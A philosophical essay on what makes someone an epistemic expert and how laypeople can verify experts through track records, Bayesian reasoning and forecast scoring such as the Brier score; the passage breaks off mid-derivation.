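A defender of the power definition might say that the power isn't really Max's, because he can answer perhaps 95 out of 100 hard questions with his phone and perhaps two without it. But measuring people's power without outside help would be too strict. Goldman counts knowing when to consult a data bank as part of expertise, and the physics article Hardwig discusses had 99 authors, who relied on each other for most of what was in it. We could more reasonably require an expert to contribute something to the answer, for example by choosing between sources or working out how they apply to the case, whereas Max contributes only the question. But this requirement concerns how someone arrives at answers, so anyone who adopts it has conceded that power alone is not enough for expertise.

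One could also credit the power to Max and Andrew together. Croce argues in *For a Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* that groups can be experts. In one of his examples, each engineer in a team runs part of a test on a new material for drones, and a computer combines the results. The team then knows that the material is resilient enough, although no single engineer does. But Max and Andrew would be an odd team, since Andrew does all the work.

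I think most defenders would say that a better reply is to admit that Max is not a mathematician but insist that he is still an excellent source.

Goldman asks what Google is "if not an expert, or at least a 'meta-expert'", since it can direct people to authoritative sources. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true does about as well asking Max as asking Andrew. The same may be true of asking people who publish proofs that were found by an AI system and that they cannot follow. A good source need not believe what she says. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes a creationist teacher who reliably tells her students that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. TL1 measures power by a person's beliefs, but this is a reason to measure it by her answers.

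This reply successfully defends the power definition as an account of who is worth asking, but not as an account of the ordinary word "expert", which seems to require something that Andrew has and Max lacks.

### Understanding

Croce thinks understanding is the missing requirement. On his definition, an expert understands a domain better than most people do. She can fit a truth into a wider body of beliefs, sees many connections between those beliefs, and appreciates which of them matter. Neither Denny nor Max understands the answers he gives. Grundmann agrees that this is an advantage of the definition, because nobody comes to understand a subject just by hearing what is true in it. Oliver Scholz also stresses understanding, but he treats it as a symptom of expertise, which makes it more likely that a person is an expert but isn't strictly necessary.

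Grundmann's counterexample is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920). Grundmann describes him as grasping the correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs of them or understanding why they were correct. He says Ramanujan was still clearly an expert, and that lay mathematicians should have deferred to him because he was extremely reliable.

The Ramanujan example is less decisive than it looks, because Grundmann assumes that understanding mathematics requires being able to give proofs. Croce's definition asks for a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, and Ramanujan may well have had that to an exceptional degree. Grundmann's appeal to deference would also make Max an expert, since Max is extremely reliable too. But if someone produced true theorems without asking anybody and with no idea how they were connected, it would be hard to deny that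 he had some kind of mathematical expertise.

### Evidence and the skill to use it

Goldman considers two definitions based on evidence. Under E1, an expert has substantially more or better evidence about a domain than most people in the comparison class. E2 also requires her to regularly match her degrees of belief to her total evidence. Neither definition mentions truth, so we can call a scientist an expert without waiting decades to find out whether her theories were true. Goldman does not think this is much of an advantage, because it may just be hard to know who the experts are. He also worries that people with different standards of evidence will disagree about who qualifies, though he suggests that reasonable standards may overlap enough to leave plenty of clear cases.

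E1 and E2 do not obviously exclude Max. Andrew's word is excellent evidence about mathematics, far better than most people have, and Max believes what it supports. Both definitions also admit people with a lot of misleading evidence. A physician who had read every medical book of the eighth century, and believed each claim exactly as much as was justified at the time, would satisfy both even if nearly all his treatments were useless.

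Grundmann's own definition, EA, deals with both problems by requiring an expert to have more evidence about the domain than the majority, to reason from it better than they do, and to be sufficiently competent as a result. Max fails because he cannot reason from mathematical evidence, and the physician fails if his evidence and reasoning do not lead him to enough truths. *What is an expert?* makes a related proposal, that this kind of expertise is the capacity to give strong justifications for a range of claims in a domain. Max lacks this capacity because the only justification he could give is that Andrew said so.

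Ramanujan is a problem for these definitions too. If he had no proofs, it is unclear what evidence he was reasoning from. Grundmann could count mathematical intuitions as evidence, but then the main sign that Ramanujan had good evidence would be that his answers kept turning out true. EA still seems the most plausible of the rivals, partly because it keeps a competence requirement and so includes most of what the power definition was meant to capture.

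### Helping laypeople and advancing research

Some definitions say what experts are for. Goldman's CAP counts someone as an expert in a domain if and only if she has the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks there that they could not manage on their own. Quast (2016), in *Expertise: A Practical Explication*, thinks we have the concept of an expert because people have limited time and ability and need to know whose help is worth getting. Roughly, his experts are authorities who can reliably and creditably perform difficult services for which they have a special responsibility. This explains well why the word "expert" matters. The condition that the success be creditable might also exclude Max, whom CAP seems to count as an expert.

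Some experts are no help to laypeople, which is a problem for any definition that requires them to be. Croce describes a chemist, Shyler, who makes important discoveries but works alone as far as she can and cannot explain anything to a beginner. Goldman concedes in a note that teaching is a separate skill, and says that people usually earn the label "expert" by being able to do the difficult task itself. Leefmann and Lesle (2018), in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust*, adopt the weaker condition that an expert must be a good informant for somebody, perhaps only for another expert. Shyler meets this condition because other chemists can read her publications. But Grundmann imagines an expert who has just lost the ability to speak and write after a stroke and still thinks clearly about her subject. She cannot inform anybody, yet it would be strange to say that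 the stroke had ended her expertise.

Quast later defines someone as an expert in contrast to a particular client, whom the expert is disposed to serve adequately. Croce finds this mixture of dispositions and services largely problematic. The definition suits a patient, who wants to know what a doctor can do for her. But it would make Shyler an expert for her colleagues and not for her neighbours, although her knowledge of chemistry is the same in both cases.

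Croce defines experts by their capacity to advance their field, which they do by giving true answers to its disputed questions. Besides understanding, this takes qualities such as curiosity, creativity and perseverance. Marie Curie and Shyler qualify, but Denny does not. Grundmann objects that an expert on the origin and quality of wine need not advance any science. He adds that mathematicians have helped biology and economics make enormous progress without becoming experts in either. The same doubt arises with a cardiologist who has never published but whose diagnoses are almost always correct. Croce could reply that the wine expert advances her field whenever she settles where a disputed bottle came from. But if that is enough, advancing a field is not very different from answering new questions truly, which the power definition already requires.

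### Does an expert need recognition?

On another view, people become experts when others accept them as such. Goldman cites Matt Stichter's blunt version, in which someone declares that he is an expert and is told, "Only if we say you are." Goldman answers that an expert who has just arrived in a new town and an undiscovered genius are both experts despite having no reputation, and that a charlatan with a splendid reputation still lacks expertise.

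Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023), in *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, defend a more limited version. They argue that nobody can be an expert on matters affecting the public's interests unless the relevant public trusts her as one. In their main example, from September 2021, the British government's vaccine advisory committee declined to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15, while officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. Parents had to decide whom to trust before they could know who was right. Giubilini and colleagues object that a truth-based definition presupposes that we already know the truth, and laypeople who knew it would have little need of experts. They grant that people can sometimes check predictions afterwards, but note that we don't usually wait for this before calling someone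 an expert.

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that if expertise required public trust, the public could never wrongly distrust an expert, yet Giubilini and colleagues worry that it does. He also asks how many people would have to trust someone before she became an expert. Cassandra's prophecies were true even though nobody believed them. Readers today might find the old defenders of miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air, more humble and transparent than the defenders of germ theory, but it would not follow that they should believe in miasma.

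Watson seems to have the better argument. The parents' predicament shows that it can be very hard to identify an expert in time, but not that trusting someone helps to make her one. Watson notes, however, that Giubilini and colleagues treat trust as necessary and never say that it is sufficient, so the trusted charlatan is not a counterexample to their view. They also describe expertise as having features that *warrant* trust. On that reading the unknown genius can be an expert too, but then those features make her one, and the public's trust is no longer part of the definition.

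### Advisers or authorities?

These definitions also affect what a layperson should do with an expert's answer. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski hold that an authority's word should replace the layperson's own reasons, which she still has but should no longer weigh. Lackey holds that an expert is an adviser whose word is one piece of evidence among others, though possibly a very strong one.

The main argument for replacement is about track records. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, her patient answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of the questions. If the patient sides with herself in a random half of these disagreements, she will be right 75% of the time, but if she always adopts the doctor's answer, she will be right 90% of the time. Zagzebski cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time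 and a red one otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. Humans choose green about 75% of the time, so on average they would be right only 62.5% of the time.

Lackey has two good replies. First, a patient could always follow the doctor because the doctor's word outweighs her own reasons, and she would be right just as often as if it replaced them. Second, she could do better. If two of the doctor's ten errors in every 100 answers were blatant enough for her to recognise, and she overruled the doctor only in those cases, she would be right 92% of the time. Zagzebski accepts that a patient may stop regarding a doctor as an authority if his advice is absurd, as in her example of the 4,000 pills, but Lackey points out that the patient can see the absurdity only by comparing the advice with other things she knows.

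Grundmann defends replacement on different grounds. He argues that a layperson who recognises that an expert has more evidence and reasons better from it also learns that she would probably go wrong if she used her own reasons to depart from the expert's view. Replacement is sensible for most patients on most medical questions, but it doesn't help a patient whose two cardiologists disagree. She can't replace her reasons with both answers, and if she prefers the cardiologist with the better record she is already weighing evidence, so Lackey's view fits her situation better.

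Lackey is less convincing on how to pick an adviser. She suggests that even a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can tell which one explains things more clearly, listens better and is more open-minded. Those are good qualities in a doctor, but Grundmann doubts that skill in argument or teaching is much evidence of expertise, since a quack may argue and teach as well as a competent doctor or better.

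### The same record from different sources

If Max and Andrew each answered the same 100 questions, they would have the same record. Suppose both got 95 right. This is direct evidence that Max can produce true answers to questions of this kind. It is also some evidence that he understands mathematics, because most people with neither training nor a brilliant friend would have done much worse. But the score is just as likely if he borrows every answer as if he works them all out, so it doesn't favor either explanation over the other. A layperson who thought them equally probable before seeing the record should still think so afterwards.

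The difference matters when Max may lose his source. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Andrew won't answer the phone, in which case Max guesses at a yes-or-no question. Max's chance of being right falls from 0.95 to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905, which many people would accept. If Andrew dies, it falls to 0.50, and no one could have predicted that drop from Max's record.

Understanding also matters when the questions change. Denny knows 10,000 answers perfectly, but that gives us almost no evidence of how he would do on the next edition of the exam. A cardiologist who understands why a drug works has some chance of seeing that it will harm an unusual patient, while one who has only learned which drug goes with which diagnosis may not notice that the patient is unusual. The two could have identical records until such a patient arrived. Even a real expert can have a poor basis for a particular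 answer. *Expert authority and its assessment* argues that whether someone has authority on a question depends on how well founded her belief about it is, although her expertise does not.

Borrowed answers can also make agreement between experts look like stronger evidence than it is. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose colleague Nancy reviews the scans of Matilda's patient Derek on Matilda's day off. Nancy tells Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and Matilda passes this on to Derek. Lackey thinks Matilda should not flatly assert the diagnosis, because an expert should be able to answer questions about her judgement and Matilda cannot. If Derek then consulted Nancy and heard the same diagnosis, he might think he had two opinions when he had only one. He could find this out by asking Matilda what the scans showed, even if he would not have understood a full answer.

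For many purposes, none of this matters much. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow can rely on a newsreader who knows no meteorology, as long as the newsreader keeps reading out forecasts from the same good source. Similarly, a patient with a common complaint can rely on her doctor if he has often answered the same question correctly and still has access to whatever he used to answer it.

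## How a non-specialist can find out that an expert was right

A patient who relies on her doctor because he has often been right needs a way to find out that he was right, but she has no usable medical opinions to check his answers against. Goldman adds that if she can answer some medical questions herself, it seems odd to count them as part of the doctor's expertise, since a field of expertise should consist of things that only experts can find out. Any question hard enough to test the doctor therefore seems too hard for her to check his answer.

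### How a statement comes within reach

Goldman's solution starts by distinguishing esoteric statements, whose truth a layperson cannot check, from exoteric statements, whose truth she can. He says a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to a position, such as living before or after an event, so the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another.

Goldman imagines someone in 2000 predicting that Santa Fe, New Mexico, will have an eclipse of the sun on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether she was right by looking up, without having to learn any astronomy.

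Goldman seems to have made up the eclipse date, April 22, 2130. Solar eclipses happen only at new moon, according to NASA's *Five Millennium Catalog of Solar Eclipses*, and the website Moonblink lists a new moon on February 8, 2130. A lunar month lasts about 29.5 days, so there will be another new moon around April 8 and a full moon around April 23, which rules out a solar eclipse on April 22. The argument still holds, since people can check a false prediction as easily as a true one. A layperson can also change position without waiting for the date, by checking the prediction against a list of eclipses a century early, although she is then trusting the astronomers who made the list.

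Goldman's other example is repair. When a car, an air conditioner or a human body stops working properly, untrained people often can't say which treatment would fix it. Someone else may know, and after she applies the treatment, the untrained people can see that the car starts, the room is cool or the patient is out of bed.

Laypeople do not see everything, though. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen illustrates Goldman's idea with a repairman who says, "Your whombulator is causing your figgle to spile." Nguyen says this diagnosis becomes exoteric after a successful repair. That seems too generous, because the customer learns only that the machine works again after the repairman did something to it. She still doesn't know what a figgle is, or whether it was spiling.

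### The argument in steps

Goldman concludes that laypeople can verify someone's expertise without becoming experts. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. When the person gave her answer, it was out of laypeople's reach, and they could only have guessed.
2. Laypeople know what she answered, and when.
3. They later became able to find out the true answer without her help and without her training.
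4. Her answer was true.
5. She has done this so often, or on questions with so many possible answers, that luck is a poor explanation.
6. If it wasn't luck, the best explanation is that she has information and methods that laypeople lack.
7. So this person has a way of knowing that laypeople lack.

Nguyen objects to treating all predictions as impossible for laypeople to judge when they are made. He says "It's going to rain tomorrow" is not esoteric, only not yet verifiable. Anyone can look at the clouds and make a reasonable guess. This is a good objection to the wording of premise 1, but the argument needs only a weaker premise, that laypeople could not have answered as well as the expert did. We can test that by asking some of them the same question at the same time. If the expert is right about rain on 85 days out of 100 and her neighbours are right on 70, her record shows some special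 knowledge, though much less than if they had been right on 50.

Laypeople can check an expert's answer only if they know what it was, and many everyday records don't show this reliably. People misremember what an expert told them, and experts can say things like "it will be a difficult year", which fit almost anything. In his 2016 paper, Goldman describes a layperson who writes down a weather forecaster's prediction every evening and the actual weather the next day, and then does the same for other forecasters covering the same place on the same days. This works because the forecasts are definite, dated and public. A doctor's remark during a consultation has none of these advantages unless the patient writes it down.

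Finding out the true answer can also take some work. Clouds may hide an eclipse, and people could easily miss one that covered only a sliver of the sun. Nguyen counts a test as open to laypeople if the average adult can understand its result, but he notes that this is a matter of degree, since checking an accountant's work may take some algebra. The layperson also needs to learn the result independently of the expert. A customer who has only the mechanic's word that a repaired car is safe has no independent check on the repair.

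Even then, people can disagree about whether the answer was true. For example, a forecaster says it will rain by noon, and the rain starts at ten past. The layperson should decide how to count such cases before she sees the results, or she will be tempted to favour the forecaster she already likes.

When someone's success isn't luck, a layperson can conclude that he has a special way of knowing, but not that he is an expert. Someone may predict a fire correctly because he intends to start it, and a mechanic who loosened a cable last week will find the fault quickly today. Both have a way of knowing that laypeople lack, but their success doesn't show that they are experts. Goldman says that the layperson will presumably not know exactly what the special way of knowing involves. It could be years of study, or a brilliant friend like Max's.

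### Waiting, watching and checking

A layperson can learn the true answer in at least three ways, which differ in how long they take and what else she has to assume.

A layperson can wait to see whether an expert's prediction comes true. Grundmann's examples are predictions about whether a comet will be visible on a certain day, what the weather will be in two days, and how a pandemic will develop. She can check the comet and the weather just by looking, and the expert cannot influence either. But a patient who must choose a treatment this week cannot wait to check a prediction about next year, so she has to rely on older predictions whose dates have already passed.

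A layperson can also watch a treatment work. This is often much quicker, but she then has to judge what would have happened without the treatment. Goldman accounts for this by saying that the system should recover "faster than untreated systems do". A car with a snapped belt does not mend itself, but an iced-up air conditioner may well work again after a night switched off, and human bodies recover from many ailments unaided. A recovery is therefore much better evidence of a mechanic's expertise than of a physician's. Nguyen adds that some useful tests involve no statement at all. If someone claims to be an expert axe-thrower, you can hand him an axe and point to a target.

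A layperson can also sometimes check an answer that is hard to find but easy to verify. Someone looking for the factors of 10,403 by hand might try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and would fail 25 times before reaching one that works. But as soon as she hears that the factors are 101 and 103, she can check them with a single multiplication. The combination of a safe and the location of a lost letter in an archive are also easy to check once known, and computers can now check proofs written in a formal language for people who could not follow them.

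In these cases the layperson could have judged the answer all along but could not have come up with it herself. Goldman makes a similar point in a footnote about repairs, where he says that experts can produce the right proposal when asked, as well as recognise it when somebody else makes it.

Many important questions don't have this form. A patient who asks "Is my irregular heartbeat dangerous?" and hears "no" is no better able to tell whether that's true. An answer can also be easy to check in one respect and not in another. By following a route, a traveller can confirm that it leads to the station, but not whether it was the shortest.

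### Could it be luck?

Goldman answers the worry that an expert was right by luck by pointing out that many questions have far more than two possible answers, so nobody is likely to guess right. A patient in effect asks her doctor which of tens of thousands of medicines will help. The rocket scientists who first tried to land a spaceship on the moon had indefinitely many sequences of steps to choose from.

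Suppose a stranger offers medical advice, and the patient thinks there is a 20% chance that he is an expert who is right 80% of the time and an 80% chance that he is only guessing. He answers ten yes-or-no questions, and exactly eight answers turn out to be right. The probability of this result is about 0.302 if he is an expert and about 0.044 if he is guessing, so it is about 6.9 times as likely from an expert. By Bayes' theorem, the patient should multiply her odds that he is an expert by 6.9. Her odds were 1 to 4, so they become 6.9 to 4, a probability of about 63%.

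Now suppose he answers just one question, by picking the right treatment out of 10,000, and a guesser would be equally likely to pick any of them. An expert does this with probability 0.80 and a guesser with probability 0.0001, so her odds that he is an expert rise by a factor of 8,000, from 1:4 to 2,000:1. She should be over 99.9% confident that he is an expert. This one answer is much stronger evidence of expertise than eight right answers to easy questions.

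But this result assumes that guessers pick at random and that the patient can see that the treatment was the right one. Patients can rarely assume either. Usually a patient sees only that she got better. The last two rows of the table drop these assumptions one at a time.

| What the patient learns | Probability if he is an expert | Probability if he is not | Her confidence that he is an expert |
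|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten yes-or-no answers were right | 0.302 | 0.044 | 63% |
| He picked the right treatment out of 10,000, and non-experts pick at random | 0.80 | 0.0001 | Over 99.9% |
| He picked the right treatment, and non-experts know the usual remedies | 0.80 | 0.30 | 40% |
| She recovered, and 60% of people recover untreated | 0.92 | 0.60 | 28% |

Real guessers can do better than choosing blindly from a list of 10,000 drugs, since anyone who has had a few infections can name an antibiotic. If an untrained person would pick the right treatment 30% of the time by naming whatever doctors usually prescribe, one success raises the patient's confidence only to 40%.

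In the last row, recovery is weaker evidence of expertise. Suppose the right treatment always cures the illness, but 60% of patients get better without it. An expert's patients recover 92% of the time, because he picks the right treatment for 80% of them and 60% of the rest recover anyway. A guesser's patients recover about 60% of the time. A patient's own recovery should therefore raise her confidence that she saw an expert from 20% to only about 28%, however many drugs there were to choose from.

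A correct answer to a hard question makes guessing unlikely, but the person may have copied it. *Five Millennium Catalog of Solar Eclipses* (Espenak and Meeus 2008) covers the years from 2000 BCE to 3000 CE, so anyone who can use it can predict solar eclipses for the rest of their life. Suppose the patient's neighbour, who is interested in astronomy, correctly answers a question about eclipses that has 10,000 possible answers. Before he answered, the patient thought there was a 20% chance that he was an expert (right 80% of the time), a 5% chance that he copied from a catalogue (always right) and a 75% chance that he was guessing. Afterwards, she can practically rule out guessing, and should think there is about a 76% chance that he is an expert and a 24% chance that he copied.

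Checking more eclipse predictions won't help her find out whether her neighbour is an expert or is copying from the catalogue. Experts of this kind sometimes make mistakes and we are assuming the catalogue doesn't, so each further correct answer makes copying more likely. She would do better to ask about something too recent for the catalogue, such as when a newly discovered comet will be visible. If she only wants to know about eclipses, a neighbour who copies carefully is a reliable source.

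### Fields where there is little to check

Grundmann accepts that laypeople can check predictions about comets and repairs, but he thinks track records have "very tight limitations" and are not generally useful for finding experts.

He says that many fields, including biology, history, politics, mathematics and philosophy, do not make predictions. Goldman also says in his 2016 paper that people can be experts about the past, or about subjects with no dates at all, such as the laws of physics. But the argument requires only questions that laypeople can't answer well now and whose answers they can check later. For example, mathematicians can factor numbers, historians can say which box in an archive holds a letter that nobody has looked for yet, biologists can say which seedlings will have white flowers, and political scientists forecast elections.

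Grundmann's list is therefore too long, but he is partly right. Philosophy seems to have hardly any questions that become exoteric, and in history some of the most important questions, such as why a war began, never do. A historian's success in finding letters is some evidence that he knows the period well, but much weaker evidence that he is right about why the war began.

In other fields, experts do make predictions, but laypeople can't interpret the results. Goldman's example is a physicist who predicts what will happen in a particle accelerator. He suggests that the layperson ask other, undisputed experts whether the read-out confirmed the prediction, but she must already know whom to trust. Nguyen has a better answer. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. A layperson can trust the engineers because of what they have built, and trust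 the physicists because the engineers do. This supports the parts of physics that engineers use, but gives much less support to a claim about a new particle that no engineer has needed.

Some expert claims have no visible result, such as a working reactor, that a layperson can check. Grundmann describes a German television debate from January 2019 about nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, denied that levels around the legal limit were harmful. He was quick-witted and had common sense on his side, while the epidemiologist who opposed him argued awkwardly and cited countless studies. If the gases do shorten some elderly people's lives a little, no viewer will see this happen. Grundmann advises the audience to find out which of the two men belongs to the relevant scientific community and what most of its members think. The advice is sensible, but it assumes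 that laypeople know that science selects competent people. It is hard to see how they could know this if they had never seen scientists get anything right.

Grundmann also objects that track records presuppose scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories are at least close to true, even in what they claim about things nobody can observe. Philosophers disagree about realism, and he is right that anyone who treats successful predictions as a sign of a true theory has to assume it. But laypeople don't usually need to know whether the expert's theory is true. If an astronomer has predicted 50 eclipses correctly, we have good reason to expect her to be right about the next one, even if later physicists reject everything she believes about gravity. Ptolemy could predict roughly where Mars would appear, although he was wrong about what it orbits. Realism matters when a patient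 infers that her doctor's explanation of her illness must be true because his treatment worked. She should be careful about that inference anyway, for the same reason as the customer with the figgle.

### Repairs that nobody needed

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that a record of repairs can help someone choose between two mechanics, but points out that mechanics also give advice. If your new brake pads work well, that is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not good evidence that you needed new ones. You could ask how often your friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but your friends may drive differently or on different roads. Levy thinks a proper comparison would need a wide sample of drivers, randomly assigned to mechanics.

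This objection is stronger than Levy makes it sound, because needless repairs improve a mechanic's record. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, imagines ten friends who have used the same mechanic for years and have always found that she charged the best price and fixed the problem permanently in one visit. He calls this an "exoteric record of expert success" and thinks it should give you some confidence in her honesty as well as her skill. It should if the friends noticed the problems themselves. But if she found them, some may never have existed, and her record would still count those as problems fixed in one visit.

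Guerrero says that laypeople ideally need two records, one showing that the expert succeeds and another showing that she is honest. As signs of dishonesty he lists faking data, quoting out of context, refusing to let other experts assess one's work, and selling one's opinion. He is not very hopeful that laypeople can find either record, because many are missing, private or too technical for them to understand.

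A layperson can test some expert advice. If one mechanic has just fitted new brake pads, the customer can drive to another and see whether he recommends replacing them. She can also ask the first mechanic for the old pads and compare their thickness with the minimum in the manual. Both methods let her check whether the advice was right, though the second relies on the manual, which is itself another expert's opinion.

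Medical advice is harder to test. Take the two cardiologists who disagree about whether an irregular heartbeat is dangerous. If the patient has the procedure and is well five years later, the first can say it saved her and the second can say she never needed it. Her outcome may not settle the matter if she declines the procedure, either. Suppose the first doctor thinks an untreated patient has a 10% chance of a stroke within five years, and the second thinks the chance is 1%. If she starts out undecided between them, declines the procedure and stays well, she should become only about 52% confident that the second doctor was right. If she has a stroke, she should be about 91% confident that the first was right, but by then it is too late to prevent it. She would learn far more from the records of many similar patients, some treated and some not.

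### When people disagree about whether it worked

Levy thinks that in the disputes philosophers care about most, people disagree about what counts as success, whereas a mechanic's customers agree that a car should start. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect effects of lockdowns on public health. These effects probably include harm from isolation, and they are hard to measure or to weigh against the deaths that lockdowns probably prevented.

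Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. But other research found that overall mortality tends to fall during recessions. If experts can't agree on how a past recession affected mortality, a layperson can hardly use even death counts to check their predictions.

The best response is to ask narrower questions. "How many people with COVID-19 will this city's hospitals admit next week?" has an answer that both sides could accept, and an epidemiologist who keeps getting such questions right has shown that she knows something about how the disease spreads. But she may have no special knowledge of the economy, and the public can't learn from narrow questions how much loneliness a prevented death is worth. Levy seems to be right that laypeople have no record to check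 when the question is whether the lockdowns were a good idea all things considered.

Some disputes also involve accusations of dishonesty. Levy notes that people who deny climate change claim that scientists have manipulated the temperature record. A layperson can't measure the planet's average temperature herself, so she has to trust someone else's measurements before she can check anyone's predictions about it.

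Levy argues that disputes don't tend to last where track records are clear and easy to understand. If a track record could settle a dispute, "we'd already have used it by now". He concludes that track records are no help when we really don't know whom to trust.

There is some truth in this, but it partly reflects which disputes Levy looks at. Public controversies that have lasted for decades are the ones that clear records did not settle. Judging track records only by these would be a mistake, like judging a medicine only by the patients who are still ill after taking it. People also often haven't used the records they could have used. Someone who has just moved to a new town doesn't know which local forecaster has been most accurate, and perhaps nobody has ever worked it out. She can still find out by writing down each forecaster's predictions for a few months and comparing them with the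 weather.

Levy argues more broadly that all of Goldman's criteria only extend trust from people we already trust to new ones, so they help only those who already trust the right people. This seems true of credentials and of agreement among experts. It's less true of someone who writes down an astronomer's prediction herself and then looks at the sky. She has to trust her notebook and her eyes, but not any other astronomer. Goldman claims only that such cases go "some distance" towards answering the sceptic, and Levy's objections don't refute that claim.

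### Cognitive islands

Nguyen calls a domain obvious if it produces some result whose success the average adult can recognise, and subtle if it doesn't. Aeronautical engineering is obvious, because most adults can tell that planes rarely crash. A subtle domain may still be linked to an obvious one, as particle physics is to nuclear engineering. A subtle domain with no such link is a cognitive island, where only experts can evaluate other experts.

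He thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands, and that philosophy, literary theory and perhaps macroeconomics may be others. A person with bad moral judgement will not recognise good moral advice as good, even after taking it. Someone who can't hear what is good about free jazz may conclude that the whole field is a fraud.

Goldman's argument fails on a cognitive island, because laypeople there never learn the true answers. Judging experts by their own opinions instead can lead them to trust the wrong ones. Suppose 100 yes-or-no moral questions have true answers, and a layperson gets 70 of them wrong. If she grades advisers against her own answers, one who answers every question correctly scores only 30, and one who agrees with her on everything scores 100. She will choose the second adviser, who will then make her more confident of her mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway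 echo chamber, and it can form even when nobody in it is lazy or dishonest.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral advice must be useless, because the only people who can tell who would give good advice are those who don't need it. Nguyen replies that most people fall somewhere between complete novice and perfect expert. He imagines an academic adviser, Scott, who keeps challenging Nguyen's considered opinions with new arguments. On reflection, Nguyen usually finds Scott's arguments better than his own. This gives him reason to think Scott is the greater expert, even though he is relying on his own judgement throughout. That seems right for people whose judgement is already fairly good, but a committed racist could have the same experience with a more articulate racist.

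It is less clear how many islands there are, and Nguyen allows that there may be none. He suggests number theory as a subtle domain because he can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. But finding the factors of 10,403 is also a problem in number theory, and he could check the answer in a minute. Macroeconomists make forecasts about unemployment and inflation that anyone can compare with the published figures. The philosopher Elijah Millgram, whom Nguyen discusses, goes further and thinks that every academic discipline is at least subtle, since a university dean can't judge job candidates in other fields. This shows that it is hard to rank individual engineers by reading their papers, but the dean can still see that planes stay in the air.

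Nguyen also describes domains that are nearly islands, which he calls cognitive swamps. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, when outsiders found it very hard to check what the specialists were doing. The crash eventually tested the specialists' work in a way anybody could understand, but too late for people who had already lost their homes.

A patient can often check a doctor's judgment by waiting to see whether she recovers, so Socrates was wrong to claim that only a doctor can expose a false doctor. But no one can find out by waiting whether euthanasia is wrong.

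## Telling skill from luck, easy questions and selective reporting

When waiting shows which of an expert's answers were right, a layperson has a track record to check. The percentage of right answers can badly mislead her, but she can correct for many of the errors with simple arithmetic once she knows about them.

### The forecaster who always says no

Suppose it rains on 5 days out of 100 in a dry town. A man who predicts "no rain" every morning will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about the weather. He benefits from the base rate, which is how often a given kind of event happens. If the event is rare, anyone can get an impressive percentage by always predicting that it won't happen.

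In 1884 J. P. Finley published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States. He reported that over 95% of them were correct (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). But tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, so he would have been right more often, 98.2% of the time, if he had never predicted one. His forecasts still had some value. According to *Finley Tornados*, a page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, they were a 36% improvement on chance. This means that they closed 36% of the gap between random forecasts and perfect ones, while never predicting a tornado would have closed none of it.

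The percentage of right answers can also hide real knowledge. Suppose Ines gives probabilities for the same 100 days in the dry town. On 8 days she gives a 50% chance of rain, and it rains on 4 of them. On the other 92 days she gives a 1 in 92 chance, and it rains once. If we turn her forecasts into yes or no, she is right on 91 of the 92 days and, whichever way we round the 50% days, on 4 of the 8. Her total is 95, the same as that of the man who always says no. But a farmer deciding when to cut hay would learn nothing from the man and a lot from Ines, because her eight 50% days included four of the five wet ones.

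### Scoring probabilities

To give Ines credit for this, we need a score that uses her probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the one that most forecasters now know. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the gap, and average the squares over all *n* forecasts:

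Brier score = (1/*n*) × [(*p*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²]

A lower score is better. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his numbers are twice as large.) Each of Ines's 50% days adds 0.25 whether or not it rains, so together they add 2. The 91 dry days she forecast correctly add about 0.01 in all, and the one day when rain surprised her adds about 0.98. Her total is 2.99, and her Brier score is about 0.030.

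This number means little without a baseline. Someone who knew only the base rate, and so said 5% every day, would score 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The Brier skill score compares the two:

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Ines's skill score is 1 − 0.0299/0.0475, or about 0.37. A perfect forecaster would score 1, someone no better than the baseline would score 0, and someone worse would score below 0. Wilson's *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts* treats the Brier score as a measure of accuracy and the skill score as a measure of skill. A layperson looking for an expert mainly wants to know about skill.

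This baseline is slightly unfair to Ines, because nobody could have known in advance that it would rain on exactly 5 days. Brier suggested estimating the base rate from past climate records. In his example it rained on 3 out of 10 occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42 on his scale. A constant forecast of 20%, taken from the climate records, would have scored 0.44, so anyone who foresaw a wetter period than usual would have got some credit.

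### Why honesty pays

Brier was worried about forecasters "playing the system", by which he meant announcing whatever would score best instead of what they believed. His score removes that temptation. Suppose that Ines believes the chance of rain is *q* but announces *p*. She expects a penalty of (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and of *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, and this works out as:

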